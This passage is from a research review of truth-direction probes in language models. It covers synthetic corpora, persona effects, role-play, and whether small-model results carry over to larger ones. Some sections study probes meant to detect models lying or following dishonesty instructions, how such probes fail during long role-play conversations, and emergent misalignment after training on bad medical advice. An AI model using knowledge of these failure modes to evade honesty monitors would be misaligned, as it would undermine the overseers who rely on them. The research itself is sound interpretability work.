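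They also found that contrast-consistent search did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but did as well as with a balanced set, or better, when every solution was wrong. The second result does not fit the simple account of normalisation. In both cases truth and the appended answer are completely aliased, so subtracting the averages should remove them both. Canavan and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it.

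The opposite failure occurs when the planted variable does not stand out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a different label-free method, which searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. The planted rule was that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. The word is plainly visible in the text, but the method did no better than guessing because the model does not associate the sun with good poems.

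### Partial and complete control of the data

One planted variable is enough to refute a general claim. If a method that is supposed to find truth finds Banana instead, it has failed regardless of what else the model learned from the web, and a generated corpus would add little to that result. But a probe that doesn't respond to Banana, Alice or Bob has passed only three tests, and only a fully generated corpus comes with a complete list of the other variables the probe could be tracking.

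Fine-tuning also leaves the origin of a truth direction uncertain. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained a small addition to each model's weights, which may have changed only the answer and left the model's original computation of the truth in place. That would explain why the middle layers worked best. Retraining all the weights only lowered the average share of the gap closed from 56% to 53%, so the result doesn't depend much on training just a small addition. It could still depend on pretraining, which had already favoured Alice's answers over Bob's before either name appeared. In the corpus of arithmetic agents, neither set of answers was favoured in this way.

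Pretrained models have the advantage of working with real language and with facts that are true regardless of how the researchers label them. On some tasks, frequency in the training data is also an unlikely explanation for the probes' success. Web text rarely contains the sum of two particular four-digit numbers, yet the best probe closed 81% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's easy sums and tested on Bob's hard ones.

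A useful next step would be to fine-tune on invented facts, so that pretraining could not favour either character, and to vary the number of characters. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model keeps every character's answer available at all times, because the residual stream has limited space. If the probes have been detecting Alice's answer rather than the truth, adding a hundred other characters should make her answer harder to detect when someone else is named. Adding them should matter much less if the probes detect the truth, which all the characters share.

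## Predictions about truth tested in models pretrained on web text

In the corpus of paired facts, representing truth helped a model predict text because the truth of one statement was evidence about the truth of the next. If the same process explains truth directions in ordinary models, false statements should cluster in natural documents, and a model should rely less on its own knowledge after reading false statements. Under the persona hypothesis, a model should also represent whether its answer will be truthful before giving it, and training it to be truthful on one topic should make it more truthful on others. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, with mixed success.

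### False statements in the same document

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a dataset that labels whether each event mentioned in a document happened. They kept 71,274 mentions from 2,913 documents, all labelled either "certainly happened" or "certainly did not happen". The negative label applied to 2.09% of them. If the negative labels were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both have one 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.090%, about twice as high.

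Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as false assertions clustering in news articles, but the documents come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) added the labels in *MAVEN-FACT* and told annotators to judge from the text alone whether each event happened. An accurate sentence such as "The storm did not reach the coast" therefore gets the negative label, while an invented battle in a hoax article gets the positive one. The analysis shows that reports that something did not happen cluster, as they would in an article about a cancelled tournament, but it does not show whether false statements do.

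Negative labels also cluster only weakly within documents. If one mention has a negative label, the chance that another mention in the same document has one rises from 2.1% to 4.3%. Knowing the first label would reduce uncertainty about the second by only about 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.08 bits per sequence in the main corpus of paired facts. The evidence can add up, since a document has about 24 labelled mentions on average. However, the increase from 2.1% to 4.3% depends heavily on long documents, because a document with 50 mentions contributes 1,225 pairs and one with 10 contributes only 45. When every document counts equally, the share of negative labels varies between documents only 23% more than it would if the labels were scattered at random.

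It remains plausible that falsehoods cluster on the web, for example on a site that promotes a flat Earth. Testing this would require documents whose claims someone has checked against outside evidence.

### Natural sentences paired by the researchers

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether a truth direction forms when the training text consists of ordinary sentences. They used CounterFact, a collection of simple statements about facts such as people's birthplaces and languages. They made false versions by replacing the correct answer with another of the same kind, such as one language with another. They then joined the sentences into pairs, with both sentences true in 99% of pairs and both false in the rest.

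They trained transformers with two, five or nine layers on these pairs. Unlike the models trained on four-token sequences, these had multilayer perceptrons. As before, the models first memorised and then developed a truth direction, and their confidence fell on false sequences. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer could separate true from false sequences almost perfectly. Memorisation took about the same time in every run, but how quickly confidence fell varied considerably.

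This is good evidence that the effect persists with natural wording and a more realistic architecture. It does not show whether web text provides the same incentive, because the researchers imposed the pairing themselves. Training on the same sentences paired without regard to truth would have shown how much the pairing mattered.

Each run also used only one kind of fact. A direction that separates true from false statements about languages may not do the same for statements about birthplaces, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave that question to future work. This gap matters because transfer between topics is a main reason for calling any direction a truth direction. A corpus that paired statements about birthplaces with statements about languages would fill it, because the model would have to carry information about truth from one kind of fact to the other.

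### False context in Llama 3

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B, whose pretraining they did not control. They gave it several true or several false sentences about the languages people speak, followed by an unfinished sentence of the same kind. On average, the negative log probability of the correct language was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, a 4.55-fold drop in probability. For example, a probability of 0.80 after two true sentences would fall to about 0.18 after two false ones.

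The drop could mean that the model inferred the text was unreliable, or that it picked up a simpler pattern of naming a wrong language. Since every sentence was about languages, the test also can't show whether the model treated the whole text as unreliable or only its claims about languages. Testing the model on a sentence about a language after false statements about birthplaces would help distinguish these explanations.

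Ravfogel and colleagues next tried to reverse the effect. Linear classifiers separated true from false CounterFact sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. At layer 11, they added three times the difference between the class means at every position. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false sentences.

That result cannot show which variable they moved. As with Nora and Otto, a difference between averages also includes whatever else separates the two sets, and true sentences in CounterFact are probably also more frequent in web text, easier for the model to predict and more typical of careful sources. Pushing towards truth, frequency or reliability could make the correct language more likely. Questions with a popular wrong answer would be more informative, because a push towards frequency should then make the misconception more likely.

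Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific prediction in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave versions of Llama 2 and OLMo two related statements, for example that four children are playing in some water and that the children are wet. They moved the activations of the first statement along a truth direction and measured the second statement's score along the same direction. Moving the first towards "true" should raise the second's score if the first supports it and lower the score if the first contradicts it. A general push towards "true" could not produce both effects. Their results suggest that the first statement influences the model's assessment of the second partly through this direction.

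However, the probes often responded to context that should have made no difference. The contexts tested included unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. An unrelated false sentence could be evidence that the source is unreliable, but it is hard to see what random characters would be evidence of.

### Truthfulness before the answer

An ordinary prompt doesn't name an agent, so a model would have to infer the likely speaker from the question. Joshi and colleagues fitted probes to Alpaca's activations, and these predicted from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%.

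That score, an average of F1 over the two classes weighted by size, is less impressive than it sounds. In Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, an automatic judge rated 61% of the original model's answers as untruthful. If the proportions are the same here, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would have an F1 of 46% and an accuracy of 61%. The best accuracy that Joshi and colleagues report for a probe on the activations is about 70%, only about nine percentage points higher.

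Some details support the idea that the model gathers evidence while reading. The probe did no better than guessing when it read the instruction, which was the same for every question, and it improved as it read more of the question. It beat guessing within five of the six largest topic categories, so it was not relying only on the topic. A probe that read the end of the finished answer did only slightly better than one that read the question.

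But the probe could have been detecting whether Alpaca had learned the relevant fact. If the model had learned the answers to only some of the questions, a direction separating those questions from the rest would predict truthfulness even if the model represented no persona. A useful test would be to ask the same questions in the style of an encyclopaedia and of a conspiracy forum. If the probe detects a persona, its predictions should change with the style, even when the fact is the same.

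### Truthful fine-tuning across topics

The fine-tuning results are stronger. When Joshi and colleagues rated Alpaca's answers themselves, they found that fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the rate of truthful answers from 32% to 58%, a somewhat smaller rise than the 39% to 74% measured by the automatic judge. When they left whole categories out of the fine-tuning data, such as specialised fields like law and health, the model improved on those categories almost as much as when the data included them. Fine-tuning on about 160 questions worked as well as using the full set, which suggests that it brought out an ability the model already had.

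As a control, they fine-tuned Alpaca on equally large samples from two ordinary question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The automatic judge rated 24% of answers as truthful after training on TriviaQA and 38% after training on MS MARCO, so general training in answering questions does not explain the improvement.

This control does not rule out a strategy specific to TruthfulQA, such as answering "no", which would help on every topic in the set. The much smaller gain on the second set of misconceptions fits this explanation. Researchers could fine-tune only on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and test on those whose correct answer is "no". A truthful persona should carry over to the test questions, and this training could not have taught the model a habit of saying "no".

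### Probes on models playing historical characters

If truth directions encode what the current speaker would assert, they should follow the character a model is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues studied role-play of ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and found that fine-tuning hardly changed the truth probe's scores. They also tried two kinds of training that had larger effects on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe scores again run from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

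| Training | Rise in probe score | Model defends the claim when challenged | Model reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's replies | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training starts from a written description of the character and later adds the character's reflections on itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, also makes it behave badly in general. The first two rows cover false claims that the characters would have believed. In the last row, the probe score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

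Fine-tuning had a small effect even though the model adopted the character, identifying itself as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But it usually withdrew the character's false claims when someone challenged them, often while staying in character.

The larger shifts are harder to interpret because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A model that has become more prone to deny atrocities may also assign such denials a higher probability, so the score from a probe that tracks likelihood would rise too.

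Character training also changed the truth direction. The cosine between the original probe and one refitted after training averaged 0.40 across the characters. The refitted probes gave lower scores than before to modern truths that a character's era rejected, but the original probe did not. The model also denied modern truths much more often, which supports the refitted probes' result. Both the original and refitted probes gave higher scores to falsehoods that the character believed.

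### Answers that the characters give themselves

Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as messages from the user. von Klinski and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the model would have made the statements itself. They therefore collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject basic facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

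At first, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it. All true answers then came from the assistant and all false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the character's prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was fitted on | Original prompts | Same character prompt |
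|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

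The two probes whose scores fell below 0.5 were trained on data in which honest and dishonest examples had different instructions, so truth and instruction were aliased. The score of the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed, as we would expect if the prompt had contained no information about which replies were true. But this probe scored only 0.032 when the true answer violated a formatting instruction, so removing one source of aliasing does not remove the others.

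Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row to deal with this problem. They trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, including examples in which the prompt required a wrong answer. They labelled those examples by factual correctness, which separated truth from the required answer. The probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models under both arrangements. It also scored perfectly for Llama in the tests where truth conflicted with likelihood, persona belief or compliance, but they had designed its training data with those conflicts in mind.

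### Reversals during a conversation

Such probes seem to have more trouble with long conversations than with a one-line description of a character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, one of the models von Klinski and colleagues had used. They appended "Yes" and "No" to each question in a set and fitted a probe to tell the correct answer from the wrong one. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers reversed the probe's scores. Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the fitting data, much as von Klinski and colleagues had added forced wrong answers.

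The new probe worked on opposite day but still reversed during role-play. In one conversation, the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe continued to rank answers to general science questions correctly, but it scored wrong answers above correct ones on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general ones. A conversation about the model's consciousness had a similar effect, although the correct answers to those questions are more disputable.

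The role the model plays seems to matter more than the content. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the scores switched back and forth with the side it was taking. Science-fiction stories changed them much less. The scores also reversed when Gemma was given a replay of another model's words. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one.

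This pattern does not fit a single hidden variable for the truthfulness of a whole text. In the corpus of paired facts, a false statement about France lowers the chance of a true statement about any other country. If Gemma had made a similar inference, false claims about chakras should have affected the general science questions much more. The conversations look more like the arithmetic data, in which agents are truthful about some operators and not others. The Llama 3 experiment could not have shown this difference because its false sentences and test sentence were about the same subject.

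It is unclear why the probe of von Klinski and colleagues held up when that of Lampinen and colleagues did not. Both groups included examples that required wrong answers, but they read the activations at different points. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "Yes" or "No", where the answer expected from the role may be especially prominent. Von Klinski and colleagues read them at the end of the response, and they tested no long conversations. A simple next step would be to test both probes on the same conversations.

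Fitting a new probe within the conversation would also show whether the correct answer was still readable. A fixed probe may miss it, because in *How Context Shapes Truth*, relevant context changed the direction of truth vectors in larger models more than random context did. Interventions along a fixed direction can also be unreliable, since Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

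### Likelihood, coherence and the default answer

Several probes passed the likelihood test of von Klinski and colleagues, in which examples in the prompt made a wrong answer more probable than the right one. This counts against the idea that those probes detect only what is likely in the current context. They may still detect how often a claim appears in the training text, because a few examples in a prompt cannot change that frequency.

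Coherence, meaning how well a statement fits with a larger set of connected claims, is harder to exclude. The new probe had the most trouble with fictional characters, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A fictional world has a large amount of text that states its facts consistently, so a probe that partly measured coherence would struggle there. But these questions may be difficult simply because it is less clear whether they are about fiction or reality. Researchers could plant two sets of false claims in a generated corpus, one consistent and one contradictory, with both appearing equally often, and compare their scores.

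The role-play data cannot separate truth from the default answer, which the model gives as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to detect falsehoods that contradict facts the model had demonstrably learned, so they kept only questions that the assistant consistently answered correctly. The true answer and the default answer are therefore the same on every question, just as the true answer and Alice's answer were in Mallen and colleagues' experiments. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate them, but a low probe score for the right answer could then mean that the model had never learned it. With a generated corpus, researchers could first teach a model the correct facts and then train its default speaker to get some of them wrong.

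## What is known about carrying synthetic results to larger models

Researchers can use a generated corpus to check what a direction encodes in a model trained on it. Most such models have between a few thousand and about 100 million parameters, and the result may not hold for a model with billions of parameters trained on a web corpus. A result can carry over in three respects. The larger model may also have a direction that separates true from false statements (existence), its direction may encode the same variable (meaning), and the direction may appear at a similar point in training or respond to interventions to a similar degree (numerical properties). None of the experiments described so far followed a truth direction from a generated corpus to web text by changing one feature at a time. The evidence mostly concerns other internal mechanisms, architectures and the models' outputs.

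### Mechanisms found in both small and larger models

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) reports one of the most direct comparisons. It compares OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters trained on natural text, with two models of 17 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial text. One artificial corpus came from an N-gram process, which picks each token using only the few tokens before it. The other came from a grammar that expands documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences. Each document in the second corpus also had its own ranking of common and rare words, so the beginning of a document helps to predict the rest.

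They looked for three phenomena:

- Induction heads are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it.
- Function vectors are activations that summarise a task from examples and still work when a researcher copies them into another run.
- Compensation, also called self-repair or the Hydra effect, occurs when later layers contribute more to the correct prediction after a researcher disables an earlier part.

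The grammar model developed induction heads, function vectors and compensation, while the N-gram model developed none of them. OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text, had induction heads and showed compensation. Rohweder and colleagues did not test it for function vectors, to save computation, so the match between the grammar model and a model trained on natural text covers two of the three.

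The researchers attribute the phenomena to hierarchy, meaning hidden variables that influence other hidden variables. In a smaller experiment, they compared two processes with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden variable for the whole sequence. Across ten pairs of models, all three phenomena were much stronger with that variable when compensation was measured for single attention heads. When it was measured for whole layers, as in the larger models, the difference in compensation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

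Besides hierarchy, both experiments changed a simpler property of the data, whether distant text helps prediction at all. It never does in the N-gram corpus. Training on data generated with one hidden variable per document and no further levels would separate the two explanations. Either way, the same broad feature of the data seems to have produced similar mechanisms in models that differ about sixtyfold in size.

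*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) adds a small piece of evidence. Artificial sequences identified with the help of a 14-million-parameter model sped up the formation of induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model more than sequences identified with the larger model itself. But induction heads copy patterns, and a mechanism for judging truth may depend more on what the text is about.

### Compensation and the reading of interventions

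Compensation matters here because it can distort the interventions that test a truth direction. Rohweder and colleagues calculate how much a layer's activations favour the correct next token, disable an earlier layer and calculate it again:

compensation = later layer's contribution after removal − its contribution before removal

Suppose layer 5 adds 2 to the score of "Rome" and layer 8 adds 1. If layer 8 adds 2.5 once layer 5 is removed, the compensation is 1.5. The total score falls from 3 to 2.5, so a researcher who looked only at the output would credit layer 5 with 0.5 instead of 2.

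Rohweder and colleagues also offer a proof that removing one of two parts that estimate the same hidden variable will not, on average, lower the correct token's score. The proof assumes that the removed part's contribution averages about zero once the variable and the other parts are known. This is a strong assumption, because a part that carries evidence about a variable should push the prediction in a consistent direction, so the proof is less convincing than their measurements.

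Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that later parts react to the damage at all. They studied a task about factual verdicts in models from four families and found that the response of a later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the intervention, and "own" and γ are constants for each component. The line fitted 68 of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues examined. According to them, γ describes something the component does in every run. Some components always counteract part of the signal, and removing the signal also removes what they were counteracting.

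The distinction affects how to interpret a weak result. If a later component always cancels 40% of a truth signal, deleting the signal changes the output by only 60% as much as the signal's size suggests. Swapping scores between two runs is safer, because the later component then responds as it would to a natural change.

A second copy of the variable would cause more trouble, because the swap would leave it unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components and then checking which previously weak ones have become important. A researcher could similarly swap the score along one truth direction, fit a new probe to see whether the old value is still readable, and then swap both scores together. A weak effect from the first swap alone would not show that the model ignores truth.

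Compensation was stronger in the grammar model than in OLMo-1B, so the same intervention may also change a small model's output and a larger model's output by different amounts.

### Predictions that became visible after a trillion tokens

A small synthetic experiment sometimes correctly predicts an effect that a larger experiment on real text fails to confirm. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives several examples from research on architectures. Earlier work in the same series trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks and predicted that transformers would improve with Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, the improvement was generally smaller than the differences between random seeds.

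Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. These included linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

| Prediction from small synthetic models | 1.3B parameters, 100B tokens | 1.3–8B parameters, 1–2T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, a simple linear model matches a more elaborate one | Match, but all differences within noise | Match on average benchmark scores |
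| Linear models are worse than transformers at retrieving stated facts | Gap, but less convincing | Clear gap |
| Linear models are slower to learn retrieval in several steps | All models fail | Nearly all models at chance |

At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers matched the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30% fewer training tokens. The Canon model also encoded positions slightly differently. The later experiments used more text and better text, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which change made the gain visible.

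The last row remains undecided because a test can't rank models that all fail it. The test gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

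This suggests that a test of truth directions may fail to find an effect in a web-trained model because the test is not sensitive enough. The modest results with Alpaca, for example, do not rule out a persona direction. But researchers could use this argument to excuse any failed prediction, so they should show that their test would have detected an effect of the predicted size, perhaps by planting one. The comparison is also about which architectures learn better, and a corpus could predict that correctly but still be a poor guide to what a direction encodes.

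### A preference for correct solutions that depends on size

The experiments of Krestnikov with correct and wrong solutions to mathematical problems are closer to truth and less encouraging about small models. The measure of preference is

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false solution))

where the sum covers all possible wrong solutions, 12 per problem on average.

The sum is needed because comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one can make a model seem to prefer correct solutions when it does not. Suppose a model has learned only that half of the solutions are correct and that errors take 12 equally likely forms. It would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution would win every pairwise comparison, but its share of the total probability would be exactly 50%.

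These are the results for random errors at the four smallest sizes. In the last column, a perfect score is 100%.

| Parameters | Pairwise wins, main corpus | Share, main corpus | Share, second corpus | Share after training without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 97.3% |
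| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 99.7% |

In the main corpus, only the largest of these models exceeded the 50% baseline. But the last column shows that the measure is biased against small models. Even after training on correct solutions alone, the smallest model assigned more than a third of the counted probability to strings absent from its training data, so its share of 18.6% is no evidence that it preferred wrong solutions. The bias can't be subtracted precisely, because Krestnikov measured it on a different corpus with its own set of possible errors.

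The model size at which the preference appears varies between experiments. In the second corpus, it was present from 12 million parameters. In another series, tested on new problems, it was clear only from 418 million, and a model of nearly the same size with an older architecture was borderline at 51.2%. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, model size hardly affected the results, and the predictability of the errors mattered much more. The share was 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with one consistent false rule. It was 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, although the correct solution remained more probable than that particular wrong answer.

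These results are evidence against assuming that a small model's preferences match a larger model's. Krestnikov fitted no probes, so the results don't show whether a truth direction depends on model size.

The measure itself does not carry over to natural text, because it needs a complete list of possible errors and works well only when that list is short. Replacing one name in a Wikipedia paragraph could produce about 2,800 false versions. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on the original text gave the correct version 5.6% of the counted probability, when the share should have been close to 100%.

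### Effects, explanations and numbers

An effect can persist in larger models even if the original explanation for it is wrong there. Training a model on artificial data before natural text makes its later training more efficient, and earlier work on small models attributed this to a bias towards grammatical structure. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that the benefit persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, saving at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters, but they found no consistent evidence for the grammatical explanation. Similarly, large models clearly have directions that separate true from false statements, but this doesn't show that the directions arose because true statements appeared together, as they did in the paired facts of Ravfogel and colleagues.

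Numerical results are the hardest to carry over. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than larger ones to training settings such as the learning rate. When they chose settings at random, 7.9% of runs with 4 million parameters came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% of runs with 134 million. They could not see the usual relationship between model size and prediction error when they tried 4 settings per size, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. A small model may therefore lack a truth direction because it was badly tuned.

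Lourie and colleagues are optimistic about small experiments that compare architectures, provided researchers tune thoroughly and don't extrapolate too far. They caution that their approach assumes fixed training data. When the data change, two models with the same prediction error may have different abilities. Their optimism therefore doesn't extend to studies of truth directions, which change the data on purpose.

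The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar conclusion about grokking, in which a small model fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. Grokking experiments usually differ from language model pretraining in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the penalty on large weights. According to the survey, existing studies have not shown that their quantitative findings transfer directly to large-scale pretraining. The survey does not reject the qualitative findings, and it cites evidence from language models that internal mechanisms can form before the ability they support improves.

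The same caution should apply to when the truth direction appears in training on the paired facts. Each of the 512 subjects appeared about 25,000 times during the full training run, far more often than an obscure fact appears on the web. Larger models may well memorise first too, but there is no reason to expect the same delay before the truth direction appears.

The survey also describes attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations from abstract algebra. A second team found the first team's explanation incomplete, and a third found both incomplete. The researchers knew the task completely but still made mistakes about how the networks performed it, even before anyone tried to apply the explanation to a larger model.

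### Gaps that matter for truth directions

Five features of the generated corpora differ from web text in ways that could affect a truth direction.

| Feature of the generated corpora | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| One relation per model, such as countries and capitals | Meaning |
| Named agents | Existence and meaning |
| Uniform errors | Numerical properties, and possibly existence |
| No logical links between facts | Meaning |
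| True and false answers that are equally hard to compute | Existence |

If the synthetic training data contains only one relation, such as countries and their capitals, a direction that seems to mark false statements could mark only wrong capitals. This is unlikely to cast doubt on whether truth directions exist in larger models, because probes on those models have transferred between subjects as different as number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary.

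The arithmetic corpus of Joshi and colleagues contains named agents, so the direction found in a model trained on it may represent names. The model may also fail to develop a direction for truth value that it would develop from web text without named agents.

In the paired facts, unreliable sequences get nearly everything wrong, and every wrong attribute is equally likely. Real unreliable sources are right most of the time. Suppose half of all sources make errors in 2% of their statements and the other half in 20%. After a true statement, the next statement from the same source is true with probability 0.899, and after a false one with probability 0.816. Using the truth or falsity of the first statement to predict the second would reduce a model's loss by only about 0.004 bits, less than half of the smallest reduction with which Ravfogel and colleagues still found a direction. Long documents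 provide more evidence, which could make up for the difference, but nobody has tested this.

The lack of logical links between statements in synthetic data mainly affects what a truth direction represents. The negations and implications in natural text add another way that representing truth helps a model predict text, and they make frequency a worse substitute for truth. A direction learned without them may represent only familiarity, even if the direction in a web-trained model represents more.

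Equal difficulty could make synthetic results too pessimistic. Even without any agents, Krestnikov's larger models slightly favoured correct solutions over unpredictable errors. A web-trained model might therefore develop a truth direction even where the persona hypothesis predicts none.

### A graded series of corpora

Researchers could test these gaps with a series of corpora that starts with the paired facts and adds one feature of natural text at a time:

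| Added feature | Result that should hold if the direction encodes truth |
|---|---|
| Several relations in each sequence | A probe fitted to some relations works on the others |
| Longer documents by unnamed sources that are mostly right | The probe gives a low score to a good source's error |
| Popular misconceptions alongside scattered errors | The probe follows truth where a misconception is more frequent |
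| Negations and implications | Switching one statement changes predictions about what it implies |
| Natural wording | All of the results above remain |
| A large amount of ordinary web text | A probe fitted to planted facts works on ordinary facts |

An existing language model could write the sentences so that the wording is natural, and the researchers would check each one against the planted facts. In the last corpus, the planted documents should describe invented people and places, so that the web text contains no information about them. The researchers would still know every variable in the planted part.

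Each corpus needs the control suggested for the paired facts, in which the truth of one statement gives no evidence about the truth of another. Researchers should also write down the effect they expect from each intervention before training, and compare each model with the best possible predictor for its own corpus.

Training models of several sizes is practical for most of the series. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. Researchers could tune the small models carefully on every corpus and train the largest only on the mixture with web text.

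If the direction disappears at some stage, the feature added at that stage is the first possible cause to check. It may not be the only cause, because two features can interact. For example, popular misconceptions might disrupt the direction only when the model lacks information about who is writing. Removing one feature at a time from the most complex corpus would help find such interactions.

The most important test is to train a model on a mixture of planted documents and web text, since the same model would then contain a direction with a known meaning and an ordinary truth direction. A probe would be fitted to the planted facts, with truth, frequency and source varied independently. If it also separated true from false statements about real cities, that would be much better evidence about the ordinary direction than existing experiments provide. A failure would be harder to interpret,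 because the planted documents might have been too rare for the model to learn from. Repeating the test with a larger share of planted documents would help rule that out.
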